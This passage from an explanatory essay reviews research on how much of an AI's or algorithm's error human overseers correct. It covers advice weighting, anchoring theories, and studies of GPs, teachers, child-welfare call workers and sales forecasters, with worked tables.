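| 30 | 44% | 0.23 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Two good estimators will often disagree by 10 units but almost never by 50, so a gap of 50 almost certainly means the advisor is a poor estimator. If you knew the advisor was as good as you, the best weight to give their advice would be 0.5, however far it was from your own estimate.

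In this example, the best response to very distant advice is to barely move. The people in the experiments discounted distant advice much less steeply, but they may still have been rational, since the right response depends on what they believed about the advisor and how sure they were of their own knowledge. If you know that an advisor is good but are unsure about yourself, a large gap is evidence that your own estimate is poor, and you should give the advice more weight.

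An overseer checking a new AI tool in a field they know well has good reason to treat an answer far from their own as a sign that the tool has failed. An overseer who has read that the AI outperforms most people may instead take the difference as a sign of their own ignorance. That inference is reasonable on average, but it leads them to follow the AI when it is badly wrong.

### Advice from algorithms

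Recent experiments suggest that people give AI advice fairly high weight. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave advice an average weight of 0.41 when it came from a personal AI and 0.44 when it came from a human expert. These averages may be inflated because they exclude advice within five units of the first forecast, which people are most likely to ignore. When participants saw recommendations from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they put a weight of about 0.37 on the company's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own forecast. With those weights, a person whose own forecast was right would remove only 35% of an error that both AIs made.

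The most direct evidence on how distance affects the weight people give advice comes from medicine. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) written descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in GPs' software, and could revise their own. They had to retype their answer even if they kept it, so that no one would keep an estimate just to avoid typing.

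The GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average. They moved 10.2 points toward the calculator's figure, and their average weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in research on advice. They ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure completely in 27%. Only 12% of their final answers were near the midpoint between the two estimates. If the calculator were wrong, many GPs would therefore remove all of its error and many others none. Few would remove about half, even though the average weight is close to one half.

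Large disagreements hardly reduced the calculator's influence. When the gap was small, each extra point of disagreement moved the GPs' estimates by about 0.78 points. At a gap of 50 points, an extra point still moved them by roughly 0.6. The fitted curve would turn downward only at a gap well beyond the scale's maximum of 100 points. This is again closer to the stimulus-response model than to social judgment theory. By contrast, in an earlier study of 15 GPs that Pálfi and colleagues cite, the experienced GPs claimed to ignore a cancer risk calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment.

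The GPs were probably right to move so far. QCancer is a validated tool, the advice was its real output, and the researchers thought the ideal weight was close to 1. But the same habit would do harm if the calculator were wrong. If a GP correctly estimated a patient's risk at 5%, but the calculator gave 55% because somebody had entered the wrong symptoms, a weight of 0.54 would raise the GP's final estimate to 32%. The study included no planted errors, so it can't show whether GPs would have caught such a mistake. The participants had also volunteered for a study about algorithms, so they may have trusted algorithms more than most doctors do.

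Half of the GPs were told how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no detectable difference to how much they changed their estimates. GPs changed their estimates more when they were less certain, as measured by the range they gave around their first estimate. This is sensible if doctors know when they are unsure, but it means that an AI's errors do the most damage in the cases the overseer finds hardest to judge.

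If people whose first estimates were correct gave algorithmic advice the same weight however far it was from their own, they would remove the same share of every error in the advice. The GPs came fairly close to weighting advice this way. The section on workplace overrides returns to this possibility.

### When an AI contradicts a confident person

Many AI systems give a verdict instead of a number, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. A verdict has no measurable numerical gap from a person's opinion, but it can still contradict that opinion weakly or strongly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this with 377 people, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated how likely the person was to be over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then change their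 answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. If an answer counts as correct when it is on the right side of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time before seeing the verdict and 66% after.

In 79% of cases people didn't change their answer, mostly because the AI agreed with them. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they held with near certainty. When people thought there was at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 and the AI chose "over", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they thought the chance was at least 90% and the AI chose "under", their average estimate fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. People who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer changed their estimates by about 8 percentage points.

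A simple application of probability theory would recommend the opposite. The AI chose "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so an "over" verdict should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75. A participant with good grounds for an estimate of 2.5% should therefore move to about 6.6%, if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to their own. The participants moved seven times as far. But their certainty was probably not justified, because their first answers were right only 62% of the time. Moving a long way toward a more accurate AI may have corrected for their overconfidence.

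People responded in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong, which is more worrying for correction. In both cases, how far they moved depended on how strongly the verdict contradicted them. If the faces gave further clues about which verdicts to distrust, people made little use of them. Even so, the average answer among people who started out nearly certain stayed on its original side of 50%, so a study that recorded only yes-or-no decisions could have missed much of the AI's influence.

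Kovach and colleagues also looked at how people respond after the AI makes a mistake that seems obvious to them. They identified 3,122 cases in which the AI contradicted someone who was at least 90% sure and had changed at least one earlier answer, and that person moved by 5 points or less. On the next photograph, people changed their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other cases. People who rarely change their answers are more likely to produce such cases, which could explain the gap without any loss of trust. After the researchers accounted for differences between participants, the stage of the experiment, and the person's view of the next photograph, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

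This suggests that one apparent blunder does little to make people more sceptical of the AI's next answer. The evidence is limited, though, because participants never learned the true ages, and in some of these cases the AI was right and the participant wrong. The analysis also selected cases in which people had barely changed their estimates, so it can't show how often people reject an obvious mistake.

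### When the overseer's own estimate is wrong

The argument that distrust protects people from large errors assumes that the overseer formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and that this opinion was reasonably good. The formula shows that the correction fraction depends heavily on how good that opinion was. In the table below, the truth is 100, the AI's answer is 200, and the overseer always gives it a weight of 0.3.

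| Overseer's first estimate | Final answer | Residual error | Correction fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 109 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 130 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 130 | 151 | 51 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 240 | 228 | 128 | −0.28 |

An overseer whose error is in the opposite direction from the AI's does better than one who starts from the truth, because the two errors partly cancel out. An overseer who makes the same error as the AI corrects nothing, however they weigh the two estimates. An overseer whose first estimate is worse than the AI's makes the answer worse.

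The fourth row also shows why advice distance isn't a reliable measure of error size. The AI is off by 100, but the overseer sees no disagreement and, based on the evidence from Schultze and colleagues, would probably become more confident. People and AI systems may well share mistakes like this when they rely on the same misleading information, such as an incorrect entry in a patient's record. The experiments vary how far the advice is from a person's opinion, so they provide evidence about large errors only when that opinion is close to the truth.

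How often overseers' opinions are good enough depends on the task. In the experiment with photographs, the AI was more accurate than 98.4% of participants were in their first answers. An independent opinion would still have helped when the AI was wrong and the participant was right, but participants had no reliable way to identify those cases.

Overseers also often have no opinion before they see the AI's answer. Judge–advisor experiments require people to write down an estimate before they see the advice. Some organisations could adopt this as a safeguard, but most everyday review doesn't involve it. Pálfi and colleagues note that GPs don't normally estimate a patient's cancer risk explicitly before consulting a calculator. They expect that, without such an estimate, GPs' final answers would be even closer to the calculator's.

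## What happens when the overseer sees the AI's answer first

In most everyday review, the overseer sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. The cardiologists in the ultrasound trial, for example, started from an outline the AI had drawn. Without a reviewer's own first estimate, researchers can't calculate how far the reviewer moved toward the AI, so they give different people different starting numbers and compare their final answers. These comparisons provide evidence about the correction fraction and the residual error, but they rarely show whether anyone noticed a mistake.

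*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration of anchoring, which dates from 1974. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

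The two anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference between the anchors carried over into the estimates. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. It serves the same purpose as the weight of advice when people make no estimate before seeing the anchor. If someone would have been right without the anchor, and their answer contains 36% of the anchor's error, they have corrected the other 64%. Whether large errors are harder to correct depends on how the index changes as the anchor moves further from the truth, and explanations of anchoring differ on this.

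### Why people stay close to a number they have seen

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In one version of this idea, people adjust step by step and stop at the first value that seems plausible. *Connecting the dots* (Imhoff and Barker, 2023) gives the example of a police officer who has to estimate the size of a protest and would believe anything from 2,000 to 5,000 people. If a colleague mentions that the counter-protest has 150,000 people, the officer adjusts downward and stops at 5,000. If the colleague says 20, the officer adjusts upward and stops at 2,000. On this account, a counter-protest of a million would also lead to an estimate of 5,000.

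Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that an anchor changes what people remember. Someone who considers whether Gandhi lived to 86 will think of evidence that fits, such as photographs of a frail old man, and will still have it in mind when they estimate his age at death. A more distant anchor should bring to mind evidence for a more distant age, but only while such evidence exists. Nobody can recall anything that suggests Gandhi lived to 271, so the anchor's effect should eventually stop growing as the anchor gets more distant.

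A third possibility is that the anchor changes how people use numbers without changing what they believe. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons give the example of a giraffe's weight in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*. A thousand pounds may sound reasonable, but after someone has mentioned 15 pounds it sounds enormous, so people write down a smaller number. According to Imhoff and Barker, this theory, known as scale distortion, predicts that the anchor's pull keeps growing in proportion to its distance. If the theory is right, an overseer might record a distorted number for a patient's risk but still have an accurate sense of how ill the patient is.

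Lewis and colleagues add the simpler explanation that people avoid answers that feel extreme. In one of their experiments, 1,165 people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. They could change the expert's number by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number. Of those with a limit of 6 points, 44% moved the full 6, while 57% of those with a limit of 15 moved at least 6. The difference in limits had nothing to do with basketball, but a change of 6 felt more extreme when it was the largest one allowed.

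The result could have come from scale distortion if people were also anchoring on the ends of the permitted range. To rule this out, Lewis and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone saw the same range of numbers and only the buttons for choosing them differed. The effect remained. The researchers did not vary how wrong the anchor was, but a larger error needs a larger adjustment, so this kind of reluctance to adjust should leave more of the error uncorrected.

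Falk Lieder and colleagues have argued that it can be rational to stop thinking early, because each further step takes time and effort. In their model, as *Pause before action* (2025) describes it, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to make the change if the new value is more probable than the old one. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) showed that a mind with limited speed may do best by taking so few steps that its estimate is still biased toward its starting point.

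Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that each step removes 20% of the remaining error, and that people stop when the next step would remove less than 2 units. Someone who starts 100 units from the truth would take 11 steps and end about 9 units away. Someone who starts 1,000 units away would take 21 steps and also end about 9 units away, but if they stopped after 11 steps, they would still be about 86 units away. The prediction for large errors therefore depends on whether people put in more effort when they start further from the truth, and overseers who don't realise how bad the AI's answer is have no reason to do so.

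| Explanation | Why the final answer stays near the AI's | Residual as the AI's error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the edge of the plausible range | People stop at the first believable value | Grows, then stays the same |
| Selective recall | People think of evidence that fits the AI's answer | Grows while such evidence exists, then levels off |
| Scale distortion | The AI's number changes which numbers sound large or small | Keeps growing in proportion |
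| Reluctance to seem extreme | Large changes feel excessive | Probably keeps growing |
| Costly steps | More thinking isn't worth the effort | Stays about the same if people take more steps for larger errors, and grows if they don't |

### How well the explanations hold up

If people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave their answers closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized the one-way adjustment model in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) and tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people, but could not confirm it. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could respond faster. They recommend discarding the model in its current form, but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a better one.

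Röseler and colleagues cite Harris and colleagues (2019), who repeatedly failed to replicate a key result of the selective recall theory.

The findings on time also fit poorly with the idea that people stop when further thought is no longer worthwhile. However, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) report experiments in which people seemed to adapt how many adjustments they made, reaching a near-optimal balance of speed and accuracy. Time may therefore matter in some tasks and not in others. More than one explanation could also be right, since a person could both stop at a plausible value and avoid answers that feel extreme.

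For oversight, the mechanism matters less than whether a wrong number's effect on the overseer's answer levels off as the number becomes more extreme. Researchers can test this directly by using increasingly extreme anchors.

### Anchors too extreme to believe

If people adjust from an anchor only to the edge of the range they find plausible, it shouldn't matter how far beyond that edge the anchor lies. Asking whether Gandhi lived to 214, for example, should lead to about the same estimate of his age at death as asking whether he lived to 271. Imhoff and Barker cite a 2001 study by Mussweiler and Strack as evidence that extreme anchors affect estimates about as much as moderate ones do.

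Imhoff and Barker tested many distances themselves. In one experiment, they analysed the answers of 790 people who estimated how many dots were in a picture. The true number was always close to 500. Next to it was a second picture, with a caption that gave the exact number of dots in that picture, from about 100 to about 900. The caption was irrelevant to the question, but people's estimates still rose with the number in it when that number was within about 300 dots of the true answer. Beyond that distance, the estimates stayed the same. A third, preregistered experiment produced the same pattern.

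The number in the caption caused the pull. Without a caption, the second picture had the opposite effect: the more dots it contained, the fewer dots people saw in the first. This effect didn't level off. An AI that shows its answer only as a picture might therefore influence overseers differently from one that states a number, though the participants in these experiments weren't checking answers.

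If people stop at the edge of a plausible range, their answers would plateau, but a plateau doesn't prove that they do this. Imhoff and Barker suggest that people may also treat extreme numbers as less informative. They also found that the caption and a person's previous answer each pulled the next answer toward them. Scale distortion explains why these two effects add up, but stopping at the edge of a range doesn't. If this happens in real review, someone checking a long series of AI estimates would be influenced by their own last answer as well as by the AI.

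In the dot experiments, the effect stopped growing at a distance of about 60%. This seems to conflict with the advice experiments of Schultze and colleagues, in which people moved further toward more distant advice even when it was 150% away from their own estimate. The difference may be because someone looking at 500 dots can see that 900 is too many, while someone guessing the distance between two capitals may not be able to rule out a figure twice their own. The advice in Schultze's experiments also seemed to come from a person who had answered the same question, so it gave people information that a caption about another picture did not.

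### What a wide plausible range does to correction

The idea that people stop at the edge of their plausible range leads to a simple formula. Suppose the AI's answer is too high, and let *h* be the highest answer that the overseer would believe. If the AI's answer is below *h*, the overseer sees no reason to change it, so the whole error remains. If it is above *h*, the overseer adjusts down to *h* and stops. In both cases,

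*r* = the smaller of *e* and *h* − *t*

where *r* is the residual, *e* the AI's error and *t* the correct answer, as before. The correction fraction is 0 while the AI's answer is plausible, and 1 − (*h* − *t*)/*e* once it isn't.

In the table below, the correct answer is 50. A knowledgeable overseer would believe any answer up to 60, and a less knowledgeable one would believe any answer up to 150.

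| AI's answer | Error | Residual, knowledgeable overseer | Share removed | Residual, less knowledgeable overseer | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 50 | 0% |
| 150 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| 550 | 500 | 10 | 98% | 100 | 80% |

As the error grows, the share that each overseer removes stays the same or rises. If this model is right, the largest errors are not the hardest to correct, and the remaining error stops growing once the overseer no longer finds the AI's answer believable. But an overseer who knows little may believe an answer that is very wrong. The less knowledgeable overseer corrects none of an error of 100, but removes 80% of an error of 500.

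This could explain why junior radiology residents often followed the wrong cancer risks in the experiment described earlier, while advanced residents rarely did. A 40-point error may have seemed plausible to the junior residents but not to the advanced ones. Similarly, if an AI confuses thousands with millions in a financial summary, someone who knows the company would find the figure absurd, but someone who has no idea whether it earns £4 million or £4 billion could accept either.

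The model is too simple in two ways. People usually adjust somewhat even when the number they see is plausible, as the anchoring index of 36% for the spun wheel suggests. And an overseer who sees an impossible answer may discard it and redo the problem, leaving no error. Participants in anchoring experiments usually can't look up or calculate the answer, so they have little to rely on except the number they have seen. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well overseers handle absurd answers when they have the time and means to start again.

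### Experiments with an algorithm's number in view

An early experiment on anchoring by algorithms tested people with COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. People without legal training read short profiles of 40 real defendants, each with a COMPAS risk score, and gave their own ratings. One group saw the real scores lowered by 3 points and another saw them raised by 3, within the limits of the ten-point scale. The first group's ratings averaged 3.88 and the second group's 5.96. The average anchoring index, meaning the share of the difference between the altered scores that carried over into people's ratings, was 57%. Because the researchers never tried a shift of more than 3 points, they could not tell whether people would have resisted a larger one.

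Those participants were amateurs, but experts also give a good deal of weight to an AI's number. In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how closely the experts' AI-assisted answers followed the AI's estimate and how closely they followed the experts' own earlier, unaided estimate of the same image. The experts' own estimates had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

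The experts followed good advice more closely than bad advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own unaided estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. At a weight of 0.30, an expert whose first impression was correct would remove about 70% of the AI's error.

This comparison probably overstates how well the experts told good advice from bad. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the cases by how accurate each expert's earlier estimate was. Some of those estimates were unusually poor by chance. Even if the expert had ignored the AI, a second look at the image would have brought many of them closer to the truth, and therefore closer to a good AI estimate. The researchers also compared the AI's error only with the expert's, so the weights don't show whether experts put less trust in an AI off by 40 points than in one off by 10.

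Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided estimates. This could be because both groups considered a narrower range of answers plausible, but the study didn't measure that range.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

People in both of those experiments had to judge something uncertain, but in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) the right answer was easy to work out. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece checked one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could find the fair mark by counting.

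For some teachers, four of the answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the existing mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the existing mark was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the existing mark came from either an AI or a human colleague. They measured the gap between each teacher's final mark and the fair one.

| Existing mark | Fair mark | Average gap when labelled AI | Average gap when labelled human |
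|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.584 | 1.384 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.813 | 1.930 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

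Every wrong mark in the experiment was off by exactly three points, so the results show how an error's label and direction affect correction, but not how its size does. Goulas and colleagues suggest varying the size in future experiments.

Because the size of the error is known, it is possible to estimate how much of it teachers removed. If no teacher went past the fair mark or made the error worse, they removed on average 47% of a harsh error when it was labelled AI and 54% when it was labelled human. For lenient errors, the figures were 40% and 36%. These shares are low, given that teachers could find the error by counting to five.

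Teachers may have left some of the error uncorrected deliberately. In comments at the end of the survey, they wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when they mark, and a teacher might give a weak student a 4 out of kindness. Also, no group marked the same work without seeing an existing mark, so the effect of seeing the 5 can't be separated from teachers' own reluctance to give very high or very low marks.

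It is also unclear why the AI label mattered for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the marker was. But they asked about the marker's ability only after teachers had chosen a mark, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The effect was concentrated among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups and other teachers were uncertain, so the pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

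### When following the AI is sensible

Collins objects to calling this kind of behaviour anchoring bias. A number from a spun wheel contains no information about Africa, so any influence it has is a mistake. An AI's answer usually does contain information, and people who use it will sometimes be misled even if they use it well. They could avoid this only by ignoring the AI completely, including when it is right.

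His main example is a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched this figure. In the next 36 cases, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, and the researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

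Collins doubts this for several reasons. The workers had been deceived about the AI's accuracy, so trusting it was reasonable given what they knew. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the effect of time was barely significant, and the researchers didn't preregister their analysis or publish the data. Pass-or-fail answers also can't distinguish a worker who moves away from the AI's answer step by step from one who accepts it unless there is a clear reason not to.

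In that study's second experiment, people working alone did better than people with AI help when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. Collins points out that whenever a change to the procedure made people less likely to follow wrong advice, it also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks people rely on AI too little more often than too much, because the AI is better than they are at most statistical tasks.

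The pathology results support part of his argument. A ten-second countdown raised the weight that experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. However, the countdown also raised the average error of the experts' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while the AI's estimates stayed the same. Relying more on the AI was therefore sensible, and with its help the experts' average error under time pressure was 12.2 points. In the cardiology trial, too, final answers close to the AI's could reflect anchoring, an accurate AI, or both.

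The objection is weaker for the Greek teachers because the list of correct answers already determined the fair mark. The existing 5 gave them no further information, unless they thought it reflected something the list left out. Researchers could separate anchoring from the use of information by showing different people the same number and describing it either as an AI's estimate or as the result of a random draw. Any effect of the number when described as random would be anchoring in the strict sense, and any additional effect when described as an AI's estimate would come from people treating it as information.

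Collins's argument also applies better to ordinary errors than to very large ones. Suppose an AI is typically off by 5 units and an overseer working alone by 10, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The best weight to give the AI is then 0.8. If the overseer's own estimate is right and the AI is off by 5, the final answer will be off by 4, which is acceptable because the advice usually helps. If the AI is off by 50, the same weight would leave an error of 40. But, as in the earlier example of a good and a poor advisor, a gap that large is strong evidence that one of the two has failed, so the overseer should stop averaging and investigate. An overseer who has seen only the AI's answer has no estimate of their own to compare it with, so they can recognise the failure only if the answer is outside the range they consider plausible.

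## What happens when staff override algorithms at work

Unlike most participants in anchoring experiments, staff who work with an algorithm often have information that it lacks, from a phone call, a case file or a conversation with the sales team. They may also have practical reasons to accept its output, such as needing a supervisor's approval to change it. Workplace records show what people do under these conditions, but researchers who use such records can't choose which errors the algorithm makes.

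### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

The closest thing to a direct test of error size in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When the county's hotline receives a report of possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a tool that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20, with 20 being the highest risk. One part of the score predicted whether a child would have to leave home. If that part was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

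A software fault sometimes caused database queries to give the tool zeros in place of real data, including data on families' past contact with child-welfare services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Their analysis covered 11,802 hotline reports and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate.

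Workers investigated about the same share of the cases that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when the tool had applied the label. If they had followed the tool, they would have investigated fewer of these cases as the error grew. A correction fraction can't be calculated for a yes-or-no decision, but large underestimates seem to have changed no more decisions than small ones did.

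It is less clear that workers corrected overestimates. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. Among cases with lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. Supervisor approval can't explain this, because only cases with the label required it. One possible reason is that an underestimate conflicts with something workers can see, such as a long history of reports about a family. When a score is too high, a worker may find nothing alarming in the records but suspect that the tool found something they missed. The researchers did not separate small overestimates from large ones.

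It helped that the workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still had the correct information that the tool was missing. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that new staff who had always worked with a score would necessarily do as well.

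The tool showed workers a score but none of the data behind it, so they may have corrected many wrong scores without realising the scores were wrong, just by judging each case on what they knew. The researchers think that workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the data, but might also have trusted the tool's summary and stopped checking the original records.

The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a case with a high score may not have needed an investigation. Later outcomes give some support to the workers' decisions. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

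A more serious problem is that the fault was not random. It replaced real information with zeros, so the largest underestimates were probably for families with a lot of recorded history, which workers could look up. The investigation rates before and after the tool arrived also suggest that these cases were unusual. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. A low score on the screen can't have encouraged them to investigate more, so either the underestimated cases were more obviously serious than other high-risk cases, or the workers' habits had changed in some other way. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, which leaves fewer cases for studying large errors.

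The study shows that trained staff can overcome a large error when they have independent evidence against it, but not that they would have overcome the same error for a family with almost no records.

### Errors in one direction

Judges in Maryland have faced a similar problem with recommended sentences, which people calculate under the state's sentencing guidelines and sometimes get wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used these mistakes to measure how much a recommendation influences a judge. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the results, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was too low for a violent offence, and tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

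Call workers were better at correcting scores that were too low, which could have left a child in danger, while judges were better at correcting sentences that were too high. The Greek teachers in the marking experiment were more like the judges, since they removed a larger share of the error when a mark was too harsh. People may be better at correcting whichever mistake they would feel worse about, though none of these studies tested this.

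The direction of an AI's errors can easily distort a comparison of how well staff correct large and small ones. If the largest errors mostly run in the direction that staff resist, staff will seem better at correcting large errors even if size makes no difference, and they will seem worse if the largest errors run the other way. A fair comparison would need large and small errors in both directions.

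### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies that sell products usually use software to make a first sales forecast from past sales. Staff then adjust the forecast if they know about something missing from that data, such as a promotion next month. Records of these adjustments are useful for studying how people correct algorithms because the company eventually learns how much it sold.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, their adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

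Most of this benefit came from large adjustments. Small ones had little effect at best, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that they often made forecasts less accurate. Adjustments that lowered a forecast helped much more than those that raised it, and over a third of the increases at the three companies should have been decreases. If these companies had allowed staff only to lower forecasts, the adjustments would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points.

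Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because people tend to make them only when they have good information, since someone who makes a big change and turns out to be wrong may have to explain it to senior managers. Many small changes seemed to have little purpose except to show that the forecaster was doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they discuss early and leave more of the later ones unchanged as they get tired.

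When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average error went up from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, rather than the most likely level of sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. Like the teachers who took a student's illness into account, they weren't always trying to give the answer that the researchers used to measure their errors.

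Other companies' records don't show the same benefit from large adjustments. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin) analysed more than 18,000 adjustments to sales forecasts for 774 products at a multinational drug company. The smaller half of the adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy on average, but the largest quarter made the forecasts about 7% less accurate than the software's own. Staff may need confidence to make large adjustments at any company, but they don't always base them on good information.

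In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) later examined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only around half of the products, and lowering a forecast again helped more than raising it. Forecasters made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors instead.

### Why the size of an adjustment is a poor guide

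Even where large adjustments help, they don't show that people are good at correcting large errors. The studies of British companies group forecasts by how much a person changed them, not by how wrong the software was. If the software makes a large error and nobody changes the forecast, that error isn't counted among the large adjustments.

The invented cases below show how much this can matter. A negative change means the person moved the forecast away from the correct answer.

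| Case | Software's error | Change toward the correct answer | Residual error | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 10 | −4 | 14 | −40% |
| D | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| E | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| F | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| G | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Across all the cases, staff removed an average of 30% of the software's error when it was small and only 20% when it was large, because they left three of the four large errors alone. A researcher who looked only at the forecasts that people changed would miss those three cases. The one large adjustment, in case D, removed 80% of the error, while the three small adjustments removed an average of 30%, so staff would seem to do much better when they make large changes.

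Sorting by the size of the adjustment can also make people look worse at correcting large errors than they are. Someone who changes a nearly perfect forecast by 200 units has made a large adjustment to a small error. If this happens often, large adjustments will do harm on average, as they did at the multinational drug company, even if the same staff are good at correcting large errors.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) ask whether a larger adjustment signals that the forecaster has more useful information. This kind of data suits that question better, and the answer could help a manager decide which adjustments to approve. But the forecasts that nobody changed matter just as much for working out how many large errors get through.

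In company studies from the 1980s, cited by Petropoulos and colleagues, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that forecasters were more likely to adjust the forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. This suggests that cases like E, F and G are less common in practice than in the table. However, the finding concerns how likely people are to act on an error, not how much of it they remove when they do.

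Sorting by the software's error has its own drawback in forecasting, because nobody knows the correct answer until the sales figures arrive. Some of the largest errors come from events no one could have predicted, such as a fire at a rival's factory. Staff who left such a forecast alone made no mistake, but the case would still count as a large error they failed to correct. A fair test would also record what the staff knew at the time, which company data rarely include. The hotline study came closer to this, because the workers had access to records the tool was missing.

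### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Staff who have important information that an algorithm lacks may still use that information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. They call this naive advice weighting.

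Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 from past data, and a planner correctly expects a promotion to add another 200. If the planner averages the software's forecast with their own forecast of 1,200, the final forecast is 1,100, which is 100 too low. If the promotion will instead add 2,000, the planner's own forecast is 3,000 and the average is 2,000, which is 1,000 too low. The planner removes half of the software's error both times, but the remaining error is ten times as large in the second case because the software's error was ten times as large.

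Under the weighting formula given earlier, if an overseer's own estimate is correct and they always give it the same weight, the error left after their adjustment is proportional to the algorithm's original error.

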